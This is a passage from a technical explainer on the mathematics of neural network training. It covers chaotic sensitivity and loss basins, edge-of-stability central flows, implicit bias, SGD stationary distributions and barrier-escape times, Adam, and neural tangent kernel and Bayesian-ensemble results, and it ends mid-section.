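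Two networks can look different only because their hidden neurons are in a different order, which has no effect on the output. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would bring the copies back into one basin but found none. They conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, though they admit a better search might succeed. Larger minibatches, a slower build-up of the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all reduced the sensitivity, while Adam and weight decay increased it. Even with the wider network and the slower build-up, copies ended in different basins after an alteration at the start.

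Pretrained networks were much more stable during fine-tuning, but more pretraining did not always make language models more stable. On two tasks, the BERT copies with the most pretraining were the easiest to push into different basins. This may be relevant to how the hundred fine-tuned BERTs split into groups.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small gap typically grows exponentially. Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between their copies throughout training and found that it did not grow exponentially. A forecaster therefore can't use a simple doubling time to work out how much precision is needed.

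Given these results, it may be possible to predict the basin from a partly trained network. But the basin doesn't fully determine the function, because networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual examples. This may explain why Summers and Dinneen found almost the full spread in accuracy even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. Frankle's networks on CIFAR-10 would already have been committed to a basin by that point.

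### Steps too large for the smooth theory

Gradient flow follows gradient descent closely only while the curvature of the loss is small compared with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In a valley with the loss $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha S$. If $S$ is larger than $2/\alpha$, this factor is below −1, and $x$ jumps back and forth across the valley, landing further from the bottom each time. With many parameters, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

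*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons nobody has explained, until it reaches $2/\alpha$. Traditional analyses assume that it stays below this threshold. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200 and the network reached it after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to swing back and forth, the swings grew, and the loss rose. The sharpness then suddenly dropped below the threshold, the swings died down, and the cycle started again. The loss kept falling over the long run despite these short rises. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

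Damian and colleagues had explained the sudden drop in an earlier paper. Suppose that the parameters swing around a central point $\bar w$ in the direction $e$ of greatest curvature, and that $x$ is their current distance from the centre. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,e + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The middle term causes the swings, but it changes sign whenever $x$ does, so it cancels out over time. The last term pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. Because $x^2$ is never negative, this push does not cancel, and it gets stronger as the swings get larger.

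Cohen and colleagues used this to predict the average path and ignore the individual swings. Their central flow is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\alpha\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. They do not need to measure it, because only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at $2/\alpha$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

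The numerator contains the rate at which ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, and the denominator reflects how effectively the swings lower it. This formula covers swings in a single direction. The general version handles several directions at once and becomes gradient flow when the sharpness is below the threshold.

"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tests its theory on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers, using small image and sorting tasks. The central flow generally stayed close to the averaged path of gradient descent and matched the network's predictions, while gradient flow followed a different path. The paper also derives a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

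The theory explains how the learning rate can influence which solution a run reaches. In the two-weight example, the sharpness at any solution is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49). A run with a learning rate above about 0.447 therefore can't settle at (2.06, 0.49), even though the loss there is zero. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analysed this example with the central flow and found that the swings always reduce the gap between $u^2$ and $v^2$, but can stop before it reaches zero. Their formula gives a maximum gap of 3.46 for a stable end point at a learning rate of 0.5. The run described earlier started with a gap of 4 and ended with a gap of about 1.68.

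The central flow can approximate a training run even though altering one bit can change a run's course, probably because Cohen and colleagues computed every gradient from the whole dataset. Kwok and colleagues found that larger minibatches make training less sensitive, and the whole dataset is the largest possible minibatch. The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and it often fails for networks with ReLU neurons. It does not yet cover minibatches or momentum, both of which are standard in training language models.

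Calculating the central flow doesn't save any work either, because it requires tracking the sharpness and its gradient throughout the run. This takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks. Their derivation is also informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a more systematic one, and points out that no theory based on ever smaller learning rates can capture this regime, since the threshold $2/\alpha$ then becomes too large for the sharpness to reach. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers an alternative that also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then settles. In a test on a convolutional network, however, the parameters under the two flows were closer to each other than to those of gradient descent, so both flows may be missing the same effect.

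### Problems with a known end point

For some simpler problems, mathematicians can prove where training leads. The best-known result concerns linear classifiers, which choose between two classes according to the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. The data are called separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, and usually many sets do. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, with a small enough learning rate, tends toward the maximum-margin classifier from any starting point. This classifier's boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. An optimiser's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

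A small case shows why the starting point stops mattering. Suppose that the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to the positive class and that the loss is $e^{-w_1}+e^{-w_2}$, which the theorem also covers. Any two positive weights classify both examples correctly, and the margin is largest when the weights are equal. Under gradient flow, each weight follows

$$w_i(t) = \ln\!\left(t+e^{w_i(0)}\right)$$

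A run that starts at (3, 0) reaches about (3.40, 2.40) at time 10 and (6.93, 6.91) at time 1,000. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and the initial difference becomes negligible. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the loss reaches zero, and the run stops there with $u^2-v^2$ still at its starting value.

Kunin and colleagues list other cases that researchers have solved. One is a linear network that starts from specially chosen weights. Such a network has several layers but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. Another is a network with a single hidden layer that learns to imitate a second network of the same kind. A third is the infinitely wide network, whose output becomes a linear function of its parameters, so its training reduces to a standard problem in statistics.

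Deep networks in practice violate the assumptions behind these results in several ways:

- **Linearity.** The theorem of Soudry and colleagues needs an output that is linear in the weights, which makes the loss convex. A deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, as in $uv$, and its loss is not convex.
- **Separable data.** Large image classifiers can often fit all their training examples. A language model in ordinary pretraining does not come close, because the same words can have many different continuations.
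- **Unlimited time.** The approach to the maximum margin can be extremely slow, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Developers stop long before that.
- **Small steps.** Most of the solutions assume gradient flow or a learning rate that keeps training stable, and networks at the edge of stability do not meet this condition.
- **Special starting weights or infinite width.** Real networks start from ordinary random weights and have a limited number of neurons. Kwok and colleagues suspect that their wide, shallow network was less sensitive because it was closer to the infinitely wide case, but altering it at the start of training still changed the basin it reached.

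## What distribution does stochastic gradient descent follow?

Nobody can calculate where a single training run of a large network will end, but the end points of many runs might follow a simple distribution. With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps changing the parameters as long as different minibatches give different gradients. The average gradient moves the parameters toward lower loss, the minibatch noise scatters them, and after a while the two effects may balance. Physicists derived equations for this kind of motion to describe small particles jostled by the molecules of a liquid, and much of the theory of SGD uses these equations.

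### Noise around one minimum

Take a single parameter $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Suppose that each minibatch gradient is the true gradient, $h\theta$, plus an independent random error $\xi_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. One step of SGD with learning rate $\alpha$ is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)\,\theta_t - \alpha\,\xi_t$$

Each step multiplies the current position by $1-\alpha h$ and adds fresh noise with variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. Once the variance $V$ of $\theta$ has stopped changing, it must satisfy $V = (1-\alpha h)^2V + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

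$$V = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{h\,(2-\alpha h)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $h = \sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is about 0.053, so the parameter is typically about 0.23 away from the minimum. After 50 steps, only 0.5 per cent of the initial distance is left, so the starting point hardly matters. The variance grows without limit as $\alpha h$ approaches 2, which is also the threshold at which gradient descent without noise becomes unstable.

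If the errors follow a bell curve, the stationary distribution of $\theta$ is a bell curve too. When $\alpha h$ is small, we can replace $2-\alpha h$ by 2 and write the density in terms of the loss:

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}$$

Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution and $T$ the temperature. In the example $T$ is 0.05, so a point whose loss is higher by 0.05 is about 2.7 times less likely. Averaging over a minibatch of $B$ examples divides the noise variance by $B$, so the temperature is proportional to $\alpha/B$. Doubling both the learning rate and the minibatch size should therefore leave the distribution almost unchanged.

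If this formula held for whole networks, SGD would follow a known distribution, because we can compute $e^{-L/T}$ for any parameters. It does hold for some other ways of training. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a method that tries a random change to all the parameters. The method always keeps the change if it lowers the loss, and keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta L/T}$ if it raises the loss by $\Delta L$. They proved that for very small changes this is equivalent to gradient descent plus noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. The Boltzmann formula is correct for that kind of noise, but minibatch noise is different.

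### Many parameters, and the posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, extended the calculation to many parameters. They replaced the separate steps of SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous movement under a steady pull and random pushes:

$$d\theta = -\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{B}}\,C^{1/2}\,dW$$

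One unit of time is one step. The term $dW$ is a set of independent random pushes, one per parameter, each with variance $dt$ over a short time $dt$. The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, so it determines how strong the noise is in each direction.

Their solution relies on four assumptions. The noise must follow a bell curve, $C$ must be roughly constant over the region that SGD visits, the steps must be small enough for the continuous equation to apply, and the loss must be close to a quadratic bowl. The stationary distribution is then a bell curve centred on the minimum. Its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

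$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{B}\,C$$

where $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For one parameter this reduces to $\alpha\sigma^2/(2h)$, the small-step version of the formula above.

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD as a cheap way to draw from a posterior. Near the minimum, the posterior for $N$ training examples is proportional to $e^{-NL}$, a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $1/N$. (The loss here includes a term for the prior.) They looked for the learning rate that makes the distribution of SGD as close as possible to this posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For $d$ parameters the answer is

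$$\alpha^* = \frac{2B}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}(C)}$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances of all the parameters.

Even with the best single learning rate, SGD's distribution can match the posterior poorly. Suppose there are two parameters with curvature 1, noise variances of 1 and 9, a minibatch of 10 and a dataset of 1,000. The formula gives a learning rate of 0.004. The posterior variance is 0.001 for each parameter, but SGD gives the first a variance of 0.0002 and the second 0.0018. These average to 0.001, but neither is correct. Giving each parameter its own learning rate, inversely proportional to its noise, fixes this. But the noise in different parameters is generally correlated, and an exact match then requires multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the whole matrix $C$, which is too large to work with for a big network.

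By the same calculation, momentum scales the covariance without changing its shape. If the optimiser keeps 90 per cent of its velocity at each step, the covariance is ten times larger, so a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum gives about the same distribution as a learning rate of 0.1 without it.

In tests on linear regression, the measured covariance closely matched the predicted one. But these models have one minimum, and the theory covers only the region around it. Mandt and colleagues say their assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still searching. Copies of a network also separate into different basins during this phase.

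### Noise that depends on position

To compare basins, we have to let the noise vary from place to place. It is convenient to measure time so that the pull of the gradient is $-L'(\theta)$, and to write $D(\theta)$ for the local noise strength, which was the constant $T$ before. The probability density $\rho(\theta,t)$ then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which for one parameter is

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left[L'(\theta)\,\rho + \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big(D(\theta)\,\rho\big)\right]$$

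The first term in the bracket describes probability sliding downhill, and the second describes it spreading out from places where the noise is strong. In the stationary state the two must cancel everywhere, because with one parameter there is no other route by which probability could return. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{D(\theta)}\exp\left(-\int^{\theta}\frac{L'(s)}{D(s)}\,ds\right)$$

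If $D$ is constant, this is the Boltzmann distribution again. If $D$ varies, the loss at a point no longer determines the density there, so two minima with the same loss can have very different densities.

For example, let the loss be $\big|\,|\theta|-1\,\big|$. This has two V-shaped valleys, with zero loss at −1 and at 1, and a ridge of height 1 between them. Let the noise strength be 0.5 to the left of the ridge and 0.25 to the right. The formula then gives a density about 15 times higher at the bottom of the right valley than at the bottom of the left one. The right valley has 89 per cent of the total probability, although both valleys have the same depth and shape. If we halve the noise on both sides, the right valley's share rises to 98 per cent.

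Noise also vanishes if a network fits every training example perfectly under the squared-error loss, because the gradient of each example is then zero and SGD stops. Each perfect solution is a stationary state, and which one a run reaches depends on the starting point. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a related result for linear networks. It approximates the distribution of each component of what the network has learned, and finds that this distribution collapses to a single point if the training labels contain no random errors. If they do contain errors, it roughly resembles a Boltzmann distribution after a finite time, though the paper suggests that it may also collapse eventually.

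With more than one parameter, the Boltzmann formula fails if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, even if it is the same at every point. In the example with noise variances of 1 and 9, points at the same distance from the minimum have the same loss. But a point 0.03 away along the noisier parameter is about seven times as likely as one 0.03 away along the other.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, worked out what SGD minimises instead of the loss. They define a potential $\Phi$ so that the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-\Phi/T}$, with $T = \alpha/(2B)$. Under their assumptions, the distribution of SGD moves steadily toward the minimum of

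$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\theta)] - T\,H$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The potential is the same as the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points. In general, the likeliest parameters are therefore not at the minima of the loss.

They measured the noise in several small image classifiers and found that only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the directions in parameter space had noise meaningfully above zero. The noise strengths were almost the same at three stages of training, so they concluded that the noise hardly depends on the weights. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the noisy directions can change even if the strengths stay the same.

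With two or more parameters, uneven noise can also let probability flow in loops while the density at each point stays constant. Chaudhari and Soatto derive such loops by assuming that the circulating part of the motion neither gathers nor disperses probability. To look for them, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights showed slow, wave-like changes and stayed correlated over long periods, unlike ordinary random motion. This is indirect evidence at best, because a parameter drifting along a nearly flat direction would also change slowly and stay correlated for a long time without going around a loop.

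*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) avoids these complications by assuming that the noise is equally strong in all directions, though Chaudhari and Soatto found that this does not hold in real networks. Under this assumption, it derives explicit distributions for networks whose output does not depend on the overall size of their weights, and compares them to an ideal gas.

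### The long-run odds of each basin

The continuous equation follows SGD closely for any fixed length of time if the learning rate is small enough, but it is less reliable over very long runs. The time needed to reach the stationary distribution grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks, and errors can build up in the meantime. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the individual steps directly, using large deviations theory, which estimates the probability of rare events.

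They assign a cost to every path through parameter space. A path that follows the gradient downhill costs nothing, and a path costs more the harder the noise has to push against the gradient. For bell-curve noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the cost of a path $\gamma$ is

$$\int \frac{\lVert\dot\gamma(t)+\nabla L(\gamma(t))\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt$$

Among uphill paths, the integral is smallest for one that follows a downhill path in reverse. Along this path $\dot\gamma = \nabla L$, so the integrand is $2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, and the integral over a climb of height $\Delta L$ is $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$.

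Now let $B_{ij}$ be the cost of the cheapest path from basin $i$ to basin $j$. With only two basins, the ratio of their long-run probabilities is approximately

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} \approx \exp\left(\frac{B_{12}-B_{21}}{\alpha}\right)$$

A basin is likely if it is hard to leave and easy to enter. The two V-shaped valleys are not smooth enough for the theorem, but the formula still works well on them, giving odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of the right valley when the exact odds are 7.9 to 1. With more basins, each basin $i$ has an energy $E_i$, which is the smallest total cost of choosing one outgoing route for every other basin so that all the routes eventually lead to basin $i$. The long-run probability of basin $i$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-E_i/\alpha}$.

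SGD follows a Boltzmann distribution over basins, with the learning rate as the temperature. If the noise is the same everywhere, the energy of basin $i$ is $2L_i/\sigma^2$, where $L_i$ is the loss at the bottom of the basin and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so the lowest basin is the most likely. If the noise varies, SGD may spend most of its time in a basin that is not the deepest. Azizian and colleagues studied noise whose variance grows in proportion to the loss, as earlier experiments had found in deep networks. In that case, the flatness of a minimum matters more than its depth, which affects the energy only through a logarithm.

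The theorems cover a wide range of loss functions, but they require some noise in every direction. A dataset of 50,000 examples can produce minibatch noise in at most 49,999 independent directions, so a network with more parameters than that doesn't meet the condition unless someone adds noise. The theorems also apply only when the learning rate is small enough, and they don't give a numerical threshold.

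### Waiting for a rare event

The long-run odds apply only if training outlasts the mixing time. SGD can settle around one minimum in a few dozen steps, as in the first example, but moving to another basin may take far longer. To cross a ridge, the noise has to push the parameters uphill many times before the gradient pulls them back. Each bit of extra height multiplies the odds against this by the same factor, so the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. The classical formula, which goes back to Arrhenius and Kramers, is

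$$\tau \approx \tau_0\,e^{\Delta L/T}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier above the minimum and $\tau_0$ depends on the shape of the valley and the ridge. With the temperature of 0.05 from the first example, a barrier of 0.5 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000. A barrier of 1 multiplies it by about 490 million, and so does a barrier of 0.5 if the learning rate is halved.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved a law of this kind for the average time that SGD takes to reach the lowest point of the loss. They tested it on a function of two variables with three valleys. They ran SGD 500 times at each learning rate, starting in the middle valley, with the lowest valley on one side and a third valley on the other. The logarithm of the average time rose linearly with $1/\alpha$,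 and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data with $R^2 = 0.97$. SGD did not need to pass through the third valley, but some runs fell into it and took so long to get out that they largely determined the average.

Their result also implies that the exponential delay disappears if every local minimum is global, which other researchers have proved for some networks. This may help to explain why training reaches a low loss so easily. It does not mean that SGD visits the good solutions in their long-run proportions, since training succeeds if it reaches any one of them.

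Researchers have applied the exponential law to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it learns to generalise. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the delay as the time SGD needs to escape from an inferior state. If so, the logarithm of the delay should increase linearly with the minibatch size divided by the learning rate. De Luca and Silverstein proposed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, that is meant to avoid the exponential wait. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare it with SGD in one dimension in *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*.

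The law changes if very large errors in the gradient are common. A single error may then carry the parameters over the ridge, without a long series of small pushes. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) describes this case, in which the waiting time grows only as a power of $1/\alpha$. If the power were 1.5, halving the learning rate would make the wait about 2.8 times longer, whereas under the exponential law it would square the factor $e^{\Delta L/T}$. Developers often clip large gradients, so an escape may take several large errors in a row. Escaping a wide valley takes more of them than escaping a narrow one, so with a small learning rate and a long enough run, SGD spends nearly all its time in the widest valleys. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) explains that before then, the basin SGD is in depends on where it started and how long it has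 been running.

### Basins that freeze

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to observe movement between basins in a real network. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with SGD, saved copies along the way, and then trained each copy further with gradients from the whole dataset. Without minibatch noise, a copy descends to the bottom of the basin it is in. To decide whether two copies had reached the same basin, they checked whether the copies misclassified the same test images, since comparing weights would be misleading when neurons can swap places.

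Copies made early in training ended in different valleys, and copies made later ended in flatter ones. Copies made after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all ended in similar places. In most settings, this point came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. This fits the earlier finding by Frankle and colleagues that networks settle into a region well before training ends.

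They repeated the experiment 20 times for each of many combinations of learning rate and minibatch size, always from the same starting weights. More noise delayed the freezing, spread the end points further apart and led to flatter solutions on average. Test accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the task was so easy.

To explain this, they built a model with two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other. The noise is weaker where the loss is flatter, so the flatter valley is harder to leave. As training goes on, both valleys become flatter and the ridge between them grows, until crossings stop.

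At any fixed moment in this model, the stationary distribution gives the flatter valley more probability when there is less noise, just as the right-hand V gained probability when we halved the noise. In the simulations, however, more noise made SGD more likely to end in the flatter valley, because it could keep crossing between valleys until later in training, when the stationary probability of that valley was higher. Applying the stationary formula at a fixed stage of training would therefore wrongly predict that more noise makes SGD less likely to end there.

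*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also uses barrier crossing to explain why SGD prefers flat minima, but describes its picture of temperature's effect as a qualitative illustration, not a faithful simulation of minibatch training.

### Adam

Most of this theory concerns plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam's state consists of the parameters and two running averages, one of the gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares. The noise affects all three.

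*Fokker-Planck analysis and invariant laws for a continuous-time stochastic model* (Nyström, 2026) proves that a simplified, continuous-time version of Adam has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point. The loss must rise steeply enough far from the origin, but it can have several minima. The proof also requires either a small enough learning rate or an average of squared gradients that adapts less than four times as fast as the momentum. Adam's usual settings easily meet the second condition, because this average adapts much more slowly than the momentum. However, Nyström replaced the exact rule for updating the average with a simpler one, and does not claim that the real algorithm has the same stationary distribution. The paper also gives no formula for the density that could be used to compare two solutions.

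A Boltzmann distribution probably cannot fill that gap. For a process with momentum, the usual Boltzmann density depends on the loss plus a kinetic energy. If the loss is the same at $x$ and $-x$, this density stays the same when we flip the sign of the position but not the momentum. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (2026) proves that for a class of symmetric losses, no stationary distribution of a noisy version of Adam has this symmetry. So none of these stationary distributions has the usual Boltzmann form.

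*Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026) shows that the random error left after averaging the parameters over many steps of Adam approximately follows a normal distribution. This result describes the uncertainty around one end point and does not help to compare basins.

### What a real calculation would require

The formula for a single basin requires the Hessian and the noise covariance at the minimum. For a network with a billion parameters, each of these matrices has a billion billion entries. Researchers can estimate the directions of greatest curvature without writing out the whole Hessian, but the directions that matter most here are those with small curvature, where the variance is largest and SGD takes longest to settle. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001, the distance from the minimum takes about 100,000 steps to shrink to a third.

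To compare basins, one would also need a list of them and the height of the effective barrier along the most likely path between each pair. This height depends on the noise all along the path, including how often extreme noise occurs, so measurements at the minima are not enough. Small errors in the height have large effects because it appears in an exponent. If a barrier is 20 times the temperature, an error of 10 per cent in its height changes the predicted waiting time by a factor of about seven. In 2024, Azizian and colleagues still listed estimating the energies as an open problem.

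Even with all these numbers, the long-run odds apply only if the run is long enough. If it is not, the result also depends on the starting weights and on when SGD stops crossing between basins. The stationary formulas also assume a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower it during training. When it shrinks toward zero, SGD can settle permanently in one basin, and Azizian and colleagues knew of no result that gives the probability of each basin in that case.

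## When is the distribution of trained networks known exactly?

We can calculate the exact distribution of training outcomes in some simple cases, but not when SGD trains a large network. If a model is linear in its parameters, this takes only a few lines of algebra. The same algebra works for neural networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, because training changes their parameters so little that the outputs depend on those changes almost linearly.

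### Two weights and one data point

The earlier network, with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, has only one training input, (1, 1). If the desired output for that input is 1 instead of 2, the perfect solutions lie on the line $w_1+w_2=1$. Suppose both starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

As before, gradient descent never changes the difference $d=w_1-w_2$. The difference between two independent standard normal numbers follows $N(0,2)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Training ends at

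$$w_1=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad w_2=\frac{1-d}{2}$$

The network's answer to the new input (1, 0) is $w_1$, which therefore has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 over all possible starts.

If the prior is the same standard normal distribution and the data contain no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the line $w_1+w_2=1$. The sum and difference of two independent standard normal variables are independent, so the difference still follows $N(0,2)$ when the sum is fixed. The posterior is therefore exactly the distribution that training produces.

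For any linear model with enough parameters to fit its data, one can sample from the posterior under a standard normal prior by drawing starting weights from the prior and training until the loss is zero. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so training can change the weights only in directions that the inputs span. In all other directions the weights keep their random starting values, which under this prior are independent of the part that the data determine. Matthews and colleagues described this method in 2017 under the name "sample-then-optimise". All the randomness comes from the starting weights and each run gives an independent sample, so there is no mixing time.

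Real data usually contain noise, and a posterior that allows for noise does not require a perfect fit. The recipe then needs two changes, which *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces back to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. Each run adds fresh random noise to the desired outputs, and the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. If the noise has variance 1 in the two-weight example, each run draws a noisy target $y'$ from $N(1,1)$ and minimises

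$$\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-y')^2+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point. If the starting weights add up to $s_0$, the final weights add up to $(2y'+s_0)/3$. Over many runs this sum has mean 2/3 and variance 2/3, which is what Bayes' rule gives. If we kept the penalty but left out the noise in the target, the variance would be only 2/9.

Researchers use the same method to reconstruct hidden quantities from indirect measurements, as *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) describes. A posterior sample also has an explicit formula, but optimisation avoids that computation, which grows with the cube of the number of data points, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024).

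### Very wide networks

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Near the starting parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

In a very wide network, training stays within such a region because so many weights contribute to each output that each one has to move only a little. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that under the squared-error loss, the outputs of a network with $n$ neurons per hidden layer stay within a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ of the linear model's outputs throughout training. This holds if the learning rate is below a certain threshold.

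When the linear model changes its parameters to fit one example, its outputs for other inputs change too. The size of this effect depends on the tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

which is large if the same parameters push both outputs in the same direction. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In a finite network the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As the width goes to infinity, it approaches a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the variances of the starting weights.

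With $X$ for all the training inputs, $Y$ for the desired outputs and $f_0$ for the untrained network, the trained network's output is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

So the trained output is the untrained output plus a correction based on the initial errors on the training examples. In the two-weight example, the kernel is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 2 between (1, 1) and itself. The correction is half the initial error, so the trained output at (1, 0) is $w_1+\tfrac12(1-w_1-w_2)$, as before.

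For these networks we can calculate the result of a single run without doing the training. Lee and colleagues tested this on a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained to tell horses from planes in 256 small images. The calculated outputs and individual weights closely followed the real ones. They also used minibatches and momentum to train a wide residual network, a more practical image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It still behaved much like its linear version. The approximation gets worse as the dataset grows, unless the network grows too. It can also get much worse late in training with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, because some outputs then grow without limit.

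### The distribution of trained outputs

To get the distribution over all seeds, we also need the distribution of the untrained outputs. Each output is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed this for networks with one hidden layer. The outputs for several inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. Its mean and covariance kernel determine it completely.

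Let $K(x,x')$ be the covariance between the untrained outputs for $x$ and $x'$. The formula for the trained output only adds and rescales untrained outputs, so the trained outputs form a Gaussian process too. Their mean at $x$ is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$, and we can calculate their covariance from $K$ and $\Theta$. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs matched the prediction throughout training. Other researchers have used Gaussian processes to estimate how often SGD should find particular functions.

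We started from a known distribution over parameters and now have a known distribution over functions. Lee and colleagues showed that this distribution over functions is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

A small change to the two-weight example shows why. A network's output is its last hidden layer's signals multiplied by the output weights. In the linear approximation, the untrained output therefore comes entirely from the output weights, and the hidden layers' weights contribute only through their changes during training. Let $w_1$ represent the output weights and start from a standard normal distribution, and let $w_2$ represent the hidden weights and start at 0. Training changes both weights.

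The difference $w_1-w_2$ now follows $N(0,1)$, so the output for the input (1, 0) has variance 0.25 after training. With a standard normal prior for both weights, the posterior variance would be 0.5. If the prior instead fixed $w_2$ at 0, the posterior would put $w_1$ at exactly 1. Training matches neither posterior, because $w_2$ is free to move but lacks the random starting value a posterior would require.

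The mismatch disappears if we train only the output layer. The hidden layers then keep their random weights, so the model is exactly linear in the trained parameters and sample-then-optimise applies.

### Adding the missing randomness

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh found a way to train every layer and still get a posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), they add a fixed random function $\delta$ to each network. To construct it, they draw a second set of random parameters, set its output weights to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. The network's output during training is then

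$$\tilde f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta)+\delta(x),\qquad \delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$$

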